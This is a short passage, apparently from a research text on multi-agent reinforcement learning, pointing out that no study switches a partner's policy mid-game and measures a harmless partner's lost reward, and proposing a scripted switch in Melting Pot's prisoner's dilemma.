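None of these studies switches a partner at a random round to all three kinds of policy, and none reports how much reward a harmless partner loses after the switch. Melting Pot could support much of such a test. Leibo and colleagues already propose the bots' average reward as a secondary measure, and because scripts control many of the bots, adding a harmless switch to the prisoner's dilemma might require little more than a new script.
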